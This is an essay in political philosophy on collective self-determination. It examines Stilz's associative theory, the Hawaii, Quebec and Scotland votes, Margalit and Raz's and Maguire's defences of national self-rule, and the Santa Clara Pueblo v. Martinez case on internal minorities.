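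Hawaii's statehood vote shows that people preferred statehood to being a territory, which is not surprising, since the president appointed their governor and they could not vote for president. Cravalho, a supporter of statehood quoted in the Honolulu Advertiser, recalled that "all of us were seen as second-class citizens." Someone who most wanted independence could still have voted yes to end territorial status.

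Critics also dispute who should have been allowed to vote. West Hawaii Today (2019) published an opinion piece arguing that only descendants of the Hawaiian Kingdom's subjects were entitled to decide, and that American settlers and military families had swelled the electorate. By the 1960 census, 23 percent of residents had been born outside Hawaii, according to Statehood Hawaii. On the tiny island of Niihau, where all residents were native Hawaiians, 70 people voted against statehood and 18 for it. Every other precinct voted heavily in favour. The most votes against came from a precinct in an affluent white district of Honolulu, so native Hawaiians were not the only opponents.

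Statehood Hawaii calculates that only 35 percent of eligible voters supported statehood. But it counts practically every adult in the census as eligible, including people who had not registered, and people who did not vote did not necessarily oppose statehood.

The evidence is incomplete by Stilz's own standard. She recommends well-supervised plebiscites, and would want high turnout and persistent majorities over a series of votes before recognising a claim to independence. It seems fair to ask for similar evidence before deciding that such a claim has lapsed. About two thirds of Hawaii's voters favoured statehood in a plebiscite in 1940, and in 1950 voters adopted a state constitution, as Eisenhower's proclamation records. But neither these ballots nor the one in 1959 offered independence. The residents of 1959 may well have affirmed the United States by a wide margin, but we can't tell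 from the vote whether native Hawaiians did. If they did not, they could still have a claim to some self-government within the state, since Stilz includes indigenous peoples in the United States among the groups with warranted failures of affirmation.

### Whether affirmation needs a nation behind it

Miller argues that Stilz can't explain who is entitled to self-determination without relying on the national identities she wants to do without. Her theory started from Kant's view that people who cannot avoid living side by side must accept a common legal authority. This implies that the Irish must live under some state, but not whether it should be British or Irish. Stilz answers that it should be one they can affirm. Miller thinks this still doesn't explain who is entitled to self-determination. On Miller's account, a widely shared and explicitly anti-British identity made the Irish a people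 in 1918, and they could have had that identity even if their rulers had prevented them from cooperating politically at all.

Stilz replies that a people consists of those who willingly cooperate in politics, whatever their culture. Belgians, Indians and Canadians qualify as peoples, although each country contains several cultural nations. She accepts that this view comes close to "nationalism" in the sense of a shared feeling of civic participation.

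She could also say that the cause of a relationship can differ from the reason for respecting it. Two people may become friends because they grew up speaking the same language, but outsiders should respect the friendship for what it is to the two friends, not because of the language. Similarly, Irish identity may explain why people joined the independence movement, but their claim came from the movement. This answers much of Miller's objection. It works less well for people whose rulers have stopped any movement from forming, because those people have an identity but no political cooperation for outsiders to respect.

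Miller thinks that if Stilz's theory does without national identity, it becomes a form of voluntarism, on which political authority depends on people choosing it. Any group concentrated in one place could then announce that it no longer affirms its state and set up another. Stilz limits such claims by requiring that the group has been alienated for a long time, has representative institutions, and can run a minimally just government over a continuous territory. This rules out secession by a single street or by socialists scattered around a country. Even when a group meets these conditions, the risk of war or oppression can outweigh its claim.

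These limits prevent the worst fragmentation, but Stilz accepts most of the charge. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), she says that a persistently alienated minority may have a claim even if its members share only their disaffection and a willingness to govern themselves together. She is comfortable with this because she thinks a state can often satisfy the claim by granting the group autonomy rather than allowing it to secede.

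### Unwanted neighbours

If it matters so much that people affirm their political group, it seems to matter whom they will accept as members. Blake (2021) argues in *Unwanted Compatriots* that Stilz is inconsistent about this. She treats a minority's unwillingness to share a state with the majority as a strong reason to redraw boundaries, but gives almost no weight to citizens' unwillingness to share a state with immigrants, which she takes as a sign of irrational or immoral preferences.

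In *Reply to My Critics*, Stilz (2021) answers that affirmation matters because it protects people from alien rule, not because they are entitled to the company they prefer. Only the wills of "cooperators", her term for people prepared to do their part in a just political order, count in this way, and immigrants rarely threaten to impose alien rule on them. A Libyan under French government has a foreign power making her laws, whereas a French citizen whose new neighbour comes from Libya still lives under the same institutions.

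The reply succeeds for ordinary immigration. But the word "rarely" allows for important exceptions, and Hawaii may be one. Settlers who arrive under a foreign power's protection and then vote to make its rule permanent do more than immigrate. Stilz can say that the Hawaiian monarchy's former subjects had a complaint, because migration was part of how another state came to govern them. She would then have to judge migration by its effect on who rules. This is consistent with her theory, but it requires deciding case by case when newcomers are numerous and powerful enough to have that effect.

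### Affirmation that the ruler has produced

Suppose France keeps Libya for sixty years. Children learn French history at school, ambitious people move to Paris, and the last politician who wanted independence dies of old age. Libyans then vote to remain French. If their affirmation makes French rule legitimate, a conqueror can gain legitimacy by governing decently and waiting until the population accepts its rule.

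Stilz insists that affirmation counts only if it is authentic and doesn't come from fear or indoctrination, so people must be free to speak, associate and disagree. These safeguards rule out jailing separatists or censoring newspapers, but not sixty years of ordinary schooling and careers, which shape opinions in every country, including independent ones. If such influence made affirmation worthless, no state would be legitimate.

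Stilz could add that the claim to independence can lapse without excusing the annexation. The annexation wronged the Libyans who lived through it, and France may still owe something for it. But forcing independence on their grandchildren, who do not want it, would impose an unwanted government on them, as the annexation did on their grandparents.

Another way to meet the difficulty is to rely less on how people feel. Shorten, in *Citizenship and Alienation*, describes alienation in Stilz's theory as a psychological state that depends on people's beliefs. In other work, Shorten proposes understanding it structurally, as the position of people whose group is defined or placed in a way that damages their civic standing. A minority that has learned to accept second-class treatment would then count as alienated even if its members feel content. This guards against manufactured contentment, but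 it doesn't cover Libyans annexed with fully equal standing. They would not be structurally alienated, so their objection to the annexation would still have to rest on how they see it.

### From making a state to avoiding alien coercion

Stilz has revised her theory repeatedly. According to Miller, her earlier work held that states bring peoples into being, and that Canadians had a claim against annexation because they had shaped their institutions together. This view gave little support to groups that had never had a state, and by 2015 she no longer required one. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), she added a right of occupancy, which protects people's claim to keep living in the places around which they have built their lives. She also argued there that a state must represent its people's "shared political will", which she explains to Morales-Gálvez as a joint commitment to a common political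 enterprise and to certain ways of running it.

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Stilz moves her annexation case to Germany in 1945. She imagines that the United States annexes its occupation zone after a just war, and that a joint referendum approves the annexation because Americans vastly outnumber Germans. She concludes that voting is not sufficient for self-determination, and argues that it is not necessary either. A people who freely agree to let a monarch interpret their shared commitments, and keep some way to revoke that authority, can be as self-determining as a democracy. Stilz still thinks justice often requires equal votes, but on the grounds that they express equal status, not that they produce self-rule.

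A larger change concerns why self-determination matters. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) says that it serves each person's interest in avoiding alien coercion, which bears no relation to the judgments and values of the people subjected to it. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American presidential election, which George W. Bush won. She did not experience Bush's presidency as alien, because she was committed to letting the constitutional procedure decide. It would have been alien if a foreign army had installed him, even with the same policies.

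The newer account makes the member's stake easier to see, especially for people who have never taken pride in their state as something they created. A citizen who finds her parliament tedious may still object to soldiers replacing it. But this account gives less weight to the interest in making institutions. On the 2015 account, a Brazilian minds losing Brazilian law because she and her fellow citizens made it. On the newer one, she minds because she does not accept Argentina's standing to rule her. A person can accept the standing of institutions she had no part in creating, as many immigrants do, so she can have an interest in avoiding alien coercion without having helped to make any institutions.

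Stilz's newer account is still individualist. Like Altman and Wellman, she argues that a state's right to autonomy does not reduce to the rights of its citizens, but she holds that this right exists only because it serves their interests.

### Whether people may kill to keep self-rule

Stilz thinks basic rights take priority over the interest in self-determination. If a colony's people would set up a repressive regime after independence, foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate until they can sustain a just government. But the colonial power should not be the judge of this, and it may owe them help if its past exploitation left them unable to govern. Self-rule also doesn't cover everything a people might decide. Stilz argues that rich countries can't treat their high carbon emissions as an internal matter when the emissions threaten to make small island states uninhabitable.

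The hardest test of how much collective self-determination matters is whether people may kill for it. In *War and Self-Defense*, the philosopher David Rodin considers a bloodless invasion, in which a foreign army comes to take over the government and will hurt nobody unless people resist. If the right to fight a defensive war comes from each citizen's right to defend her own life, the citizens seem to have no right to fight, because they can save every life by surrendering. But most people think a country may defend itself against conquest.

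Suppose the invaders will also govern justly and give everyone equal votes, and that everybody knows they will keep their word. The citizens then stand to lose only their self-rule. One argument for letting them fight compares the army to a mugger who threatens to kill his victim unless she hands over her phone. She may not kill him just to save the phone, but she may refuse to hand it over and defend her life if he then tries to kill her. Likewise, citizens may refuse to obey the new government and defend themselves if soldiers shoot at them. This seems right, but it justifies the killing by the threat to their lives, so it doesn't allow them to ambush a column of soldiers who have not yet threatened anyone merely for disobeying.

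A duty to stay out of a country is much less demanding than a duty to submit to being killed for entering it. The interests of millions of citizens, added together as in Raz's account of collective rights, could therefore justify the first duty without justifying the second. We would not let ten thousand music lovers kill somebody to save their orchestra, and it is not obvious that ten million would change the answer. Self-rule is more important than an orchestra, and soldiers who knowingly join a conquest have less cause for complaint than an innocent bystander. But wars also kill conscripts and children, who in this case would die to spare people a change of government that leaves all their individual rights intact.

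People may kill to escape slavery, so someone who thinks alien coercion is like slavery will conclude that people may kill to escape that too. The comparison fits many actual colonies, where officials could flog people or seize their property at will, but not Libyans who can speak freely, sue the government and vote in French elections.

There is also a good practical reason for international law to let states defend their borders by force. If nobody could lawfully resist a bloodless invasion, every aggressor would promise one, and people who surrendered would have no protection when the promise turned out to be false. But this argument depends on the need to deter aggressors and on how seldom they can be trusted, so it does not show that self-rule alone is worth killing for.

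Stilz says explicitly that her argument gives people who lack self-determination no unilateral right to take territory by force. She adds that the interest of a group that is alienated but otherwise treated justly may justify imposing only moderate burdens on others. The associative view suggests that withholding cooperation is a more fitting kind of resistance. If a state depends on its citizens' willing contributions, the people it has annexed can strike, refuse to pay taxes and decline to staff its offices. The state will then have to decide whether to use violence against peaceful resisters.

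## Scotland and Quebec, and whether belonging to a nation grounds self-rule

Many Scots and Quebecers want a state of their own, although the states they live in treat them as equals. They have the same voting and other basic rights as their fellow citizens, and each group has a legislature that runs many of its affairs. On Buchanan's remedial theory, which ties independence to serious injustice, they have no claim to leave. On Stilz's associative view, they might have one if enough of them persistently failed to affirm the larger state. Defenders of national self-determination argue instead that Scots and Quebecers are nations, and that belonging to a nation matters to people in a way that supports self-rule.

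### Two referendums and a court opinion

On 30 October 1995 Quebec voted on whether the province should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. According to Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty*, the No side won 50.58 percent of the vote, with 2,362,648 votes to 2,308,360, on a turnout of 93.52 percent. The margin of 54,288 votes was smaller than the number of rejected ballots, 86,501.

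Voters in Scotland faced a simpler question on 18 September 2014: "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The UK government's *Scottish independence referendum* gives the result as 55.3 percent No and 44.7 percent Yes, on a turnout of 84.6 percent. No won by almost 384,000 votes.

Only residents of Quebec and Scotland could vote in their independence referendums. If everyone affected by a decision should have an equal vote on it, people in Ontario and England had a good case for taking part, since they stood to lose a large part of their state. Leaving the decision to Quebecers and Scots makes sense only if it in some way belonged to them.

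After the 1995 vote, the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave unilaterally. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court answered that neither the constitution nor international law allowed it. A referendum would have no legal effect by itself, however large the majority. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The talks would have to respect everyone's rights, including those of minorities, and the law would not guarantee any particular outcome. The court left it to politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question.

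On international law, the Court distinguished internal self-determination, which a people exercises within an existing state, from external self-determination, which can mean secession. The right to external self-determination belongs only to peoples under colonial rule or foreign domination, and possibly to those whose state blocks them from governing themselves internally. Quebecers were in none of these positions. Even the lawyer who argued against the federal government accepted that they were not an oppressed people, and pointed out that a Quebecer had been prime minister for almost 40 of the previous 50 years. The Court therefore saw no need to decide whether Quebecers are a "people".

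The Court derived the duty to negotiate from the right of every participant in the federation to propose constitutional changes, so the duty is not official recognition of a nation's claim. Ontario has the same right, and hardly anyone thinks Ontarians are a nation. The opinion therefore leaves open the moral question of whether belonging to a nation grounds self-rule.

Independence is still a live political question in Quebec. The Associated Press reported in *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election but fall short of majority* (2026) that the Parti Québécois had won the provincial election of 5 October and would form a minority government. Its leader has promised another referendum, though not while Donald Trump is US president. About 30 percent of Quebecers support independence, low by historical standards.

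### What a nation does for its members

The classic philosophical defence of national self-determination is an article in the *Journal of Philosophy* by the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz, whose accounts of well-being and group rights came up earlier. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, do not begin by defining nations. They ask what a group would have to be like for self-government to benefit its members, and arrive at what they call an encompassing group. It has six features:

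- Its members share a culture that covers many important parts of life, such as work, family, food and art.
- People who grow up in the group take on this culture, and it shapes their tastes and the options they have.
- People belong partly because other members recognise them as belonging.
- Membership is one of the main facts by which people identify themselves and one another.
- Nobody has to achieve anything to belong. Being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not.
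- The group is too large for all its members to know each other.

Scots and Quebecers plausibly fit this description, and so do some religious groups and social classes. Novel readers don't, because their reading gives them no shared way of life and they can be readers without anyone recognising them as such. The tennis club doesn't fit either, so Margalit and Raz can't explain why outsiders should respect its vote to open a bar.

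Membership in a nation affects a person's well-being in two ways. First, it shapes her options, because people find most of their goals in the culture around them. A woman in Quebec City who wants to write novels in French needs French-speaking readers, publishers and schools, and if the language declined, her goal would be much harder to achieve. Second, it affects her self-respect. If English-speaking Canadians treated French as the language of ignorant people, she might feel ashamed, even if nobody had insulted her personally.

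Margalit and Raz add that a group can prosper without its members doing so. An American moon landing might raise the world's opinion of the United States without making individual Americans better off. In their view, a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals. They define individualism as the view that no collective good has intrinsic value, and they deny being individualists because they think membership of an encompassing group has such value. They still count as individualists in the sense used here, which is that only individuals matter ultimately.

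### Self-government as a means

Margalit and Raz think that whether an encompassing group should govern itself depends on the circumstances, which makes the value of self-government instrumental. A minority may need its own state if the majority persecutes it, or simply neglects it and can't be persuaded to stop. In other cases independence would bring economic decline or disorder and leave the members worse off.

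Margalit and Raz consider one argument that self-determination also has intrinsic value. On this argument, membership is an important part of who people are, and they need to express it publicly, including in politics, so the group needs a political life of its own. Margalit and Raz agree that people need to express their membership publicly, but deny that this has to happen in politics. In normal times politics is one worthwhile option among many, and a Scot could join a choir instead. If she does want to express her Scottishness politically, she can campaign for Scottish causes in the British parliament, which Scotland shares with other nations.

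This reply shows that people can live well without national self-government, but not that self-government is never part of a good life. Nobody needs to play in a quartet either, but a musician who has made it her aim loses something when a sound engineer plays a recording in her place. Similarly, some Scots aim to govern Scotland together with other Scots, and seats at Westminster do not give them that, however well they use them. Margalit and Raz reject an argument about expressing one's identity, but their objection does not defeat the argument from shared aims.

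Their view of who should decide is more surprising. They distinguish the case for self-government, which depends on its benefits, from the right to self-determination, which is a right to decide whether a territory will be self-governing. A group with this right can make a binding decision even if it decides wrongly. But the right has conditions:

- The group must be a substantial majority in the territory, and an overwhelming majority must want independence over a long period.
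- Its reasons must concern the group's prosperity and self-respect. The Congolese province of Katanga could not claim the right just to keep control of its uranium mines.
- The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and it must avoid seriously damaging the just interests of other countries.

By this standard, a narrow Yes vote would not have given Quebecers in 1995 or Scots in 2014 a right to leave. A majority of 50.58 percent for independence, for example, would have been far from overwhelming.

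Margalit and Raz let the group decide mainly because they think its members are best placed to judge what it needs. This is Wellman's first explanation of group autonomy applied to larger groups, and it fails for the same reason, which is that outsiders may know more than the group does. Martin knew more about bars than the tennis club did, and an expert panel might know more than Quebecers about what would keep French alive in Quebec. Margalit and Raz themselves say that leaving the question to an impartial international tribunal would be a "far superior solution", and they reject it only because no tribunal exists that could reliably enforce its rulings.

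Suppose an outside body decided whether Quebec should secede, and correctly found that French would do best if Quebec stayed in Canada for ever. Margalit and Raz can't say that Quebecers would lose anything by not deciding the question themselves, unless they felt humiliated by it. They take such feelings seriously, since they think a group that feels persecuted can suffer much of the harm of real persecution. But many Quebecers would say they felt humiliated *because* the decision had been theirs to make. An instrumental theory can count the feeling as a harm, but not as justified.

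### Co-nationals as something like friends or family

Ruairi Maguire, a political philosopher, thinks this approach starts in the wrong place. Nobody asks the French to show that French culture needs a French state before they tell other countries to keep out, so he asks why Scots should have to show that Scottish culture needs a Scottish one. Margalit and Raz can partly answer him, because they treat the right to recover recently conquered territory as a matter of public order, like a householder's right to get her house back from a squatter before anyone examines the deeds. That explains why France need not justify itself to an invader. But it gives states an advantage simply for already existing, and Maguire wants to know why they deserve it.

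Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues that co-nationals have an intrinsically valuable relationship with one another, and that this gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. The claim is broader than a claim to self-government. If London set the opening hours of Scottish pubs against the wishes of the Scots, Scotland might still have a good deal of self-government, but in Maguire's view London would wrong the Scots unless it was preventing them from wrongfully harming somebody.

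Maguire argues for the value of the relationship between co-nationals by comparing it with friendship and family. Like those relationships, nationality contributes to people's flourishing, for example by giving them a shared literature, a secure source of self-esteem and a part in projects that outlast them. Maguire borrows the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that co-nationals can make up for their lack of closeness by the amount of good they produce together.

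Producing benefits is not enough, however. Maguire imagines a company, Omnicorp, that provides good schools, clinics and security to subscribers in a country with a useless government. If the government improved and took over these services, the subscribers would have nothing to regret. Co-nationals, unlike the subscribers, treat their relationship as valuable for its own sake, and Maguire takes this as the best available evidence that it is.

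The evidence is not very strong, because people can be wrong about which of their relationships are worth having. But the same is true of friendship, and Maguire claims only that anyone who accepts the intrinsic value of friendship and family needs a reason to deny it to nationality. Even if there is no such reason, Maguire still has to show that a valuable relationship can justify a claim to govern, and offers three grounds for this.

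Maguire thinks co-nationals' relationship deserves respect because they have built and sustained it together. Altman and Wellman's similar argument faced the problem, described earlier, that Martin could praise the tennis club's competence and still interfere. Maguire responds with the example of Tina, a gifted conductor who leads a brass band to national success. She praises her players, who have excellent taste, but never lets them choose any of the music. Maguire thinks she disrespects them despite her praise, because they have earned a say.

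Not everyone will agree, since conductors often choose the programme, and players who dislike it can find another band. But even if Tina is in the wrong, the players want a say in what they have done well, which is making music. Co-nationals, on Maguire's account, have achieved a relationship, and it is unclear why sustaining a fine literature and a sense of solidarity should entitle them to control harbour fees and income tax. Maguire replies that a nation concentrated in one territory is a whole society, with its own economy and administration. That is true of Scotland, but English nurses and Polish builders who are not Scottish by nationality also help to keep Scottish society going. If running the society is the achievement, they share the credit. The argument then supports self-rule for everyone who lives in Scotland and no longer depends on their belonging to a nation.

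Parents want their children to do well and also want to have helped. Maguire thinks that co-nationals have a similar interest in each other's accomplishments, and compares two imaginary societies. In one, people decide to spend heavily on music and art at the expense of other goals, and the arts flourish. In the other, a national minority's art flourishes because the central government subsidises it to keep the minority quiet. The first society can take more credit for its artists.

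This is a real difference, and it shows how self-rule could be part of a good instead of just a cause of it. But it supports control over some things much more than others. Quebec already collects its own income tax, favours French speakers in its immigration policy and gives French priority over English by law, so Quebecers can take a lot of the credit for the survival of French in North America. Independence would increase their share of that credit, though perhaps only slightly, and would reduce their share in what Canadians accomplish together.

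**Personal autonomy.** A person can hardly live on her own terms without certain options, and some of these are options to do things with particular people. Maguire describes villagers who want to build a church, both to have somewhere to worship and because building it together matters to them. They would lose something if a contractor built it for them. The revival of Welsh is a larger example.

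This ground comes closest to the argument from shared aims, and it is the best of the three. It identifies something that individual members lose even when outsiders govern them well, and it explains why they might care about doing even ordinary things together. But the villagers can build their church without authority over neighbours who would rather stay at home, while a government has to tax and command everybody in its territory. The value of the villagers' project gives outsiders a reason to leave them alone, but it doesn't give the villagers a right to make laws for the village.

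Maguire often relies on the example of parents, who have authority over their children as well as a claim to be left alone. They have that authority because small children can't run their own lives. In this respect, adult co-nationals are more like adult siblings, who can run their own lives and aren't entitled to tell one another what to do, even if they love one another dearly.

### Who counts as an outsider

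Many Scots also think of themselves as British. If British people also share a valuable relationship, then by Maguire's argument they have a presumptive claim to run Britain's affairs without interference. When the parliament in London makes a law for Scotland, it is hard to say whether outsiders are interfering with the Scots or the British are governing themselves.

Margalit and Raz offer a way to settle conflicts of this kind. The English may have an interest in belonging to Great Britain and not just to England, but they can justly satisfy it only if the Scots are willing to cooperate. Similarly, a person who values a friendship can't justly force the other to continue it. This is a good reason not to hold a whole nation against its will. It helps less with a woman in Edinburgh who voted No in 2014 because governing Britain with the English and Welsh matters to her, since both she and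 they are willing to cooperate. If Yes had won, her neighbours would have ended that shared project for her, and she would have lost the same kind of thing that supporters of independence say they lack.

Such a division can be deep. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the Montreal electoral district of D'Arcy-McGee voted 96.38 percent No, while Saguenay voted 73.33 percent Yes. Indigenous peoples occupy much of the province's north, and the Grand Council of the Crees was among the participants in the court case. If belonging to an encompassing group that forms a large majority in its territory can entitle Quebecers to leave Canada, similar reasoning could entitle the Crees to leave Quebec. The Court acknowledged Indigenous peoples' concerns about their rights and the boundaries of a seceding Quebec, but did not explore them further because it had already found that Quebec had no right to leave unilaterally.

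Margalit and Raz require a substantial majority partly so that independence does not create a minority problem as large as the one it solves, though they admit that this can't remove the risk altogether. Maguire says that minorities must have full political rights, and that the people entitled to non-interference are the people of Quebec as a whole. Including everyone is fair to English speakers in Montreal, but it weakens the theory, because many people in Quebec don't share the national relationship that was supposed to ground the claim. They would get self-rule because of where they live, and the national relationship doesn't explain why it would matter to them.

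Maguire is also cautious about secession. Even a well-run minority nation that votes overwhelmingly to leave might wrong its fellow citizens by taking territory over which they have rights, or by refusing a fair share of the national debt. So the presumptive claim does not by itself establish a right to independence, but it does mean that people who want to stop a nation from leaving need a better reason than that it is already well governed.

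### Whether self-determination excuses moral differences

People also appeal to national self-rule to explain why different societies may follow different moral rules. If Quebec and Ontario, or France and Japan, are entitled to work out their own ideas of justice, international standards should be modest enough to leave room for them. In *Self-Determination and Moral Variation*, Van der Vossen (2016) accepts half of this argument and rejects the other.

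The half he accepts relies on List and Pettit's discursive dilemma, which he applies to moral views. For example, a group that keeps its judgements consistent might be committed to letting markets determine who owns what, even though most of its members reject that conclusion. Van der Vossen calls the results emergent group norms. They can differ between groups, and they let people who disagree live together on terms that come from their own views without being any one person's. He adds that a group can still arrive at unjust norms, so we need independent standards to judge them.

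Van der Vossen denies that states are groups of this kind. In his example, Donna's neighbours start a campaign with signs announcing that everyone in the neighbourhood donates a kidney. Donna stays in her house and lives as before, and nobody would say that she now has to donate one. Most citizens belong to their states in the same way: they were born there and carried on with their lives. Because states control so much of people's lives, we should demand much clearer evidence that someone has joined than we would for a group that only coordinates the colour of its houses. He concludes that genuine self-determination by states is a "mirage", although secession and democracy can bring a state closer to it. A new Scottish state would have the same defect as the British one, since it too would claim everyone born there as a member.

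This conflicts with Margalit and Raz, who think that national membership is valuable partly because people don't choose it. People can't easily lose an identity they never had to earn. But both sides can be right, because growing up as a Quebecer can give a woman interests she never chose, just as growing up in a family does, without committing her to whatever other Quebecers decide.

Van der Vossen's argument works best against governments that use self-determination as an excuse. If a state denies a woman a basic right and tells foreign critics that this is how its people have decided to live, she can reply that she never agreed to let them decide it. Her reply doesn't settle how far outsiders should protect members from their own group. The argument is weaker against self-determination as a reason for outsiders to keep out of ordinary matters. Suppose an official from another town tears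 down the neighbours' signs and bans their campaign. Donna never joined it, but the official still wrongs the neighbours who did. Likewise, an outside power that rewrote Quebec's school curriculum could wrong the many Quebecers who meant to settle it together, even if the curriculum was never morally binding on the rest.

### A member who feels no attachment

Fiona is a nurse in Dundee. She grew up in Scotland but feels no particular attachment to it or to Britain, and she votes for whoever seems likely to improve the hospitals. Suppose the UK government abolished the Scottish parliament and governed Scotland exactly as well as before. The theories differ on whether she would lose anything.

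| Theory | What Fiona loses |
|---|---|
| Remedial theory | Nothing, because her basic rights are as secure as before |
| Associative view | Nothing, unless she affirmed the institutions that London abolished |
| Argument from shared aims | Nothing, because governing Scotland was never an aim of hers |
| Margalit and Raz | Nothing if Scottish culture and its standing are unharmed, but possibly a lot if they suffer |
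| Maguire | Possibly some respect that she is due as a Scot, but not the other two goods |
| Van der Vossen | No share in self-determination, because she never joined a self-determining group |

Margalit and Raz give Fiona the largest potential stake, since a culture can shape someone's options whether or not she cares about it. If employers in London came to look down on Scottish accents, Fiona would suffer along with the most fervent nationalist. They allow that not every member is tied to the group in this way, so a Scot who had fully adopted another culture might lose nothing. But Fiona's stake is in how well her group does, and good government from London could protect that.

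Maguire's first ground might give Fiona a slightly stronger claim. Someone who helps restore an old house purely for the wages can still feel insulted when a visitor sneers at the work, and Fiona has likewise helped to keep Scottish society going, whatever her reasons. But if she doesn't mind when London abolishes the Scottish parliament, it is hard to argue that she has suffered a serious loss. On all these theories, then, a nation's claim to govern itself for its own sake has to rest mainly on the members who care about doing so.

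Support for independence is a poor measure of how many people value their nation's self-determination for its own sake. A Quebecer who would vote No in every referendum might still be furious if the federal government cancelled one, because she wants Quebecers to decide whether Quebec stays in Canada.

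## Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez and the member harmed by her group's decision

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in northern New Mexico. The Pueblo made a rule that denied her children a vote and left them with no secure claim to the house they grew up in, whereas Quebecers who lose a referendum keep their homes and votes. Her lawsuit is the best-known case of an internal minority, meaning members of a self-governing group who are disadvantaged by its decisions. If self-rule can matter without the group mattering more than its members, it should be possible to defend the Pueblo's self-rule without treating Martinez as less important than the Pueblo.

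### The rule and the lawsuit

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) describes the membership ordinance that the Pueblo's council passed in 1939. Children of two members were members. If a man from the Pueblo married an outsider, their children were also members, but if a woman did, her children were not. Outsiders could not join "under any circumstances", so a woman could not avoid the rule by having her husband join.

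The rule was quite new. Santa Clara Pueblo's 1935 constitution had allowed children of mixed marriages to become members if the Pueblo recognised and adopted them, whichever parent was a member.

In 1941 Martinez married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation, still lived there as adults, and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language. But they could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office, or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after her death.

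Martinez tried to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule. When that failed, she and her daughter Audrey sued the Pueblo and its governor in federal court. They relied on the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids a tribe from denying anyone within its jurisdiction "the equal protection of its laws".

The trial court ruled for the Pueblo. It accepted that Audrey and others like her were culturally Santa Claran. But it found that the rule reflected patriarchal values that still mattered there, and it thought the people of Santa Clara should choose which of their values to preserve, because they had to live with the choice. An appeals court disagreed. It held that a rule treating the sexes differently needs a compelling justification, and that the Pueblo's rule was recent and poorly identified who belonged to the culture. Under the ordinance, a Santa Clara man's son who grew up in Chicago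 and spoke no Tewa would be a member, while Audrey was not.

On 15 May 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to one. It held only that federal courts could not hear the complaint, and did not decide whether the rule was fair or whether it broke the Act. The Pueblo had sovereign immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits unless they or a higher authority waive it. The governor had no such immunity, but Congress had let federal courts enforce the Act only by reviewing whether a tribe could lawfully detain someone.

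Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, argued that Congress wanted both to protect individual members and to strengthen tribal self-government. He thought that letting members sue in federal court would help protect them but undermine self-government. Congress had considered letting federal officials pursue or judge civil complaints against tribes but dropped the idea after several tribes objected. Marshall added that tribes had their own institutions for hearing such complaints, that many tribes could not afford federal lawsuits, and that federal judges might misunderstand disputes about custom. Congress could still authorise members to sue in federal court if tribes failed to enforce the Act.

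Justice Byron White dissented because he thought a right that nobody can enforce may be meaningless. Santa Clara's council both made the laws and judged disputes about them, so Martinez would have to take her complaint to the body she was complaining about. White also thought the majority exaggerated how much a federal court would intrude, since it would decide only whether the ordinance violated the Act.

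### Whether Martinez shares the interest behind the right

Suppose first that the right to self-determination belongs to the Pueblo as a single entity. The trial court's language fits this corporate conception, since it called membership rules basic to the tribe's survival "as a cultural and economic entity". Martinez's interests then compete with those of an entity that is more than 600 years old and whose existence may be at stake. Her interests could still prevail, because an entity can have moral standing without outranking anyone. But she can fairly ask why the Pueblo's survival should count against her beyond its importance to the roughly 1,200 members who lived there.

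If the members hold the right jointly because of interests they share, the right is partly Martinez's. Only her neighbours' interests, not the Pueblo's, can then be set against hers. The collective conception also explains why she could not cancel the right by asking a federal judge to step in. If two sisters own a house together and one asks a builder to knock down a wall, he still needs the other's permission. The Mescalero Apache Tribal Council expressed a similar worry when it told Congress that a "perpetually dissatisfied individual Indian" could disrupt a whole tribal government.

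All this assumes that Martinez had an interest in the Pueblo's governing itself, and there is good evidence that she did. She took her complaint to the Pueblo first. When she sued, she challenged only the two paragraphs that distinguished between men and women, not the ban on admitting outsiders. Her children lacked, among other things, a vote in tribal elections, which would be worth little if federal officials ran the Pueblo. So she could value its self-government as much as her neighbours did and still object to this rule, just as Ruth could want the tennis club to run itself and still object to the bar.

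Audrey is a harder case for the collective conception. If only members hold the right, she does not hold it, because the ordinance excluded her. Yet the Pueblo's decisions shaped her life as much as her enrolled neighbors' lives. A group that chooses its own members can apparently also choose whose interests count in deciding whether it has a right to choose them.

To avoid this circle, a defender should say that the right rests on the interests of everyone who shares in the Pueblo's common life, whether or not they are enrolled. On this view, Audrey is one of the people who hold the right to self-determination, and the ordinance wrongly kept her from exercising it. But somebody has to judge who shares in that life, and tribes regard that judgment as theirs to make. Marshall's opinion describes the power to define membership as central to a tribe's existence as an independent political community.

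### Preda's case against jointly held rights

In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda argues that shared interests cannot support a jointly held right. Raz's account of collective rights works only if sharing an interest adds something to the case for a duty. Preda denies that sharing an interest creates a new and weightier one, in the way that an orchestra produces a sound its instruments do not make separately. On Preda's view, people who share an interest are all playing the same note, which only gets louder.

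A shared interest must therefore count for more because more people have it. Preda accepts that the number of people affected can justify a duty, but denies that it shows who holds the corresponding right. For example, the public's interest in the news helps to justify a journalist's right to protect her sources, but the journalist holds that right. Likewise, the interests of a whole city may be needed to justify a duty to clean the air, but each resident may hold her own right to clean air.

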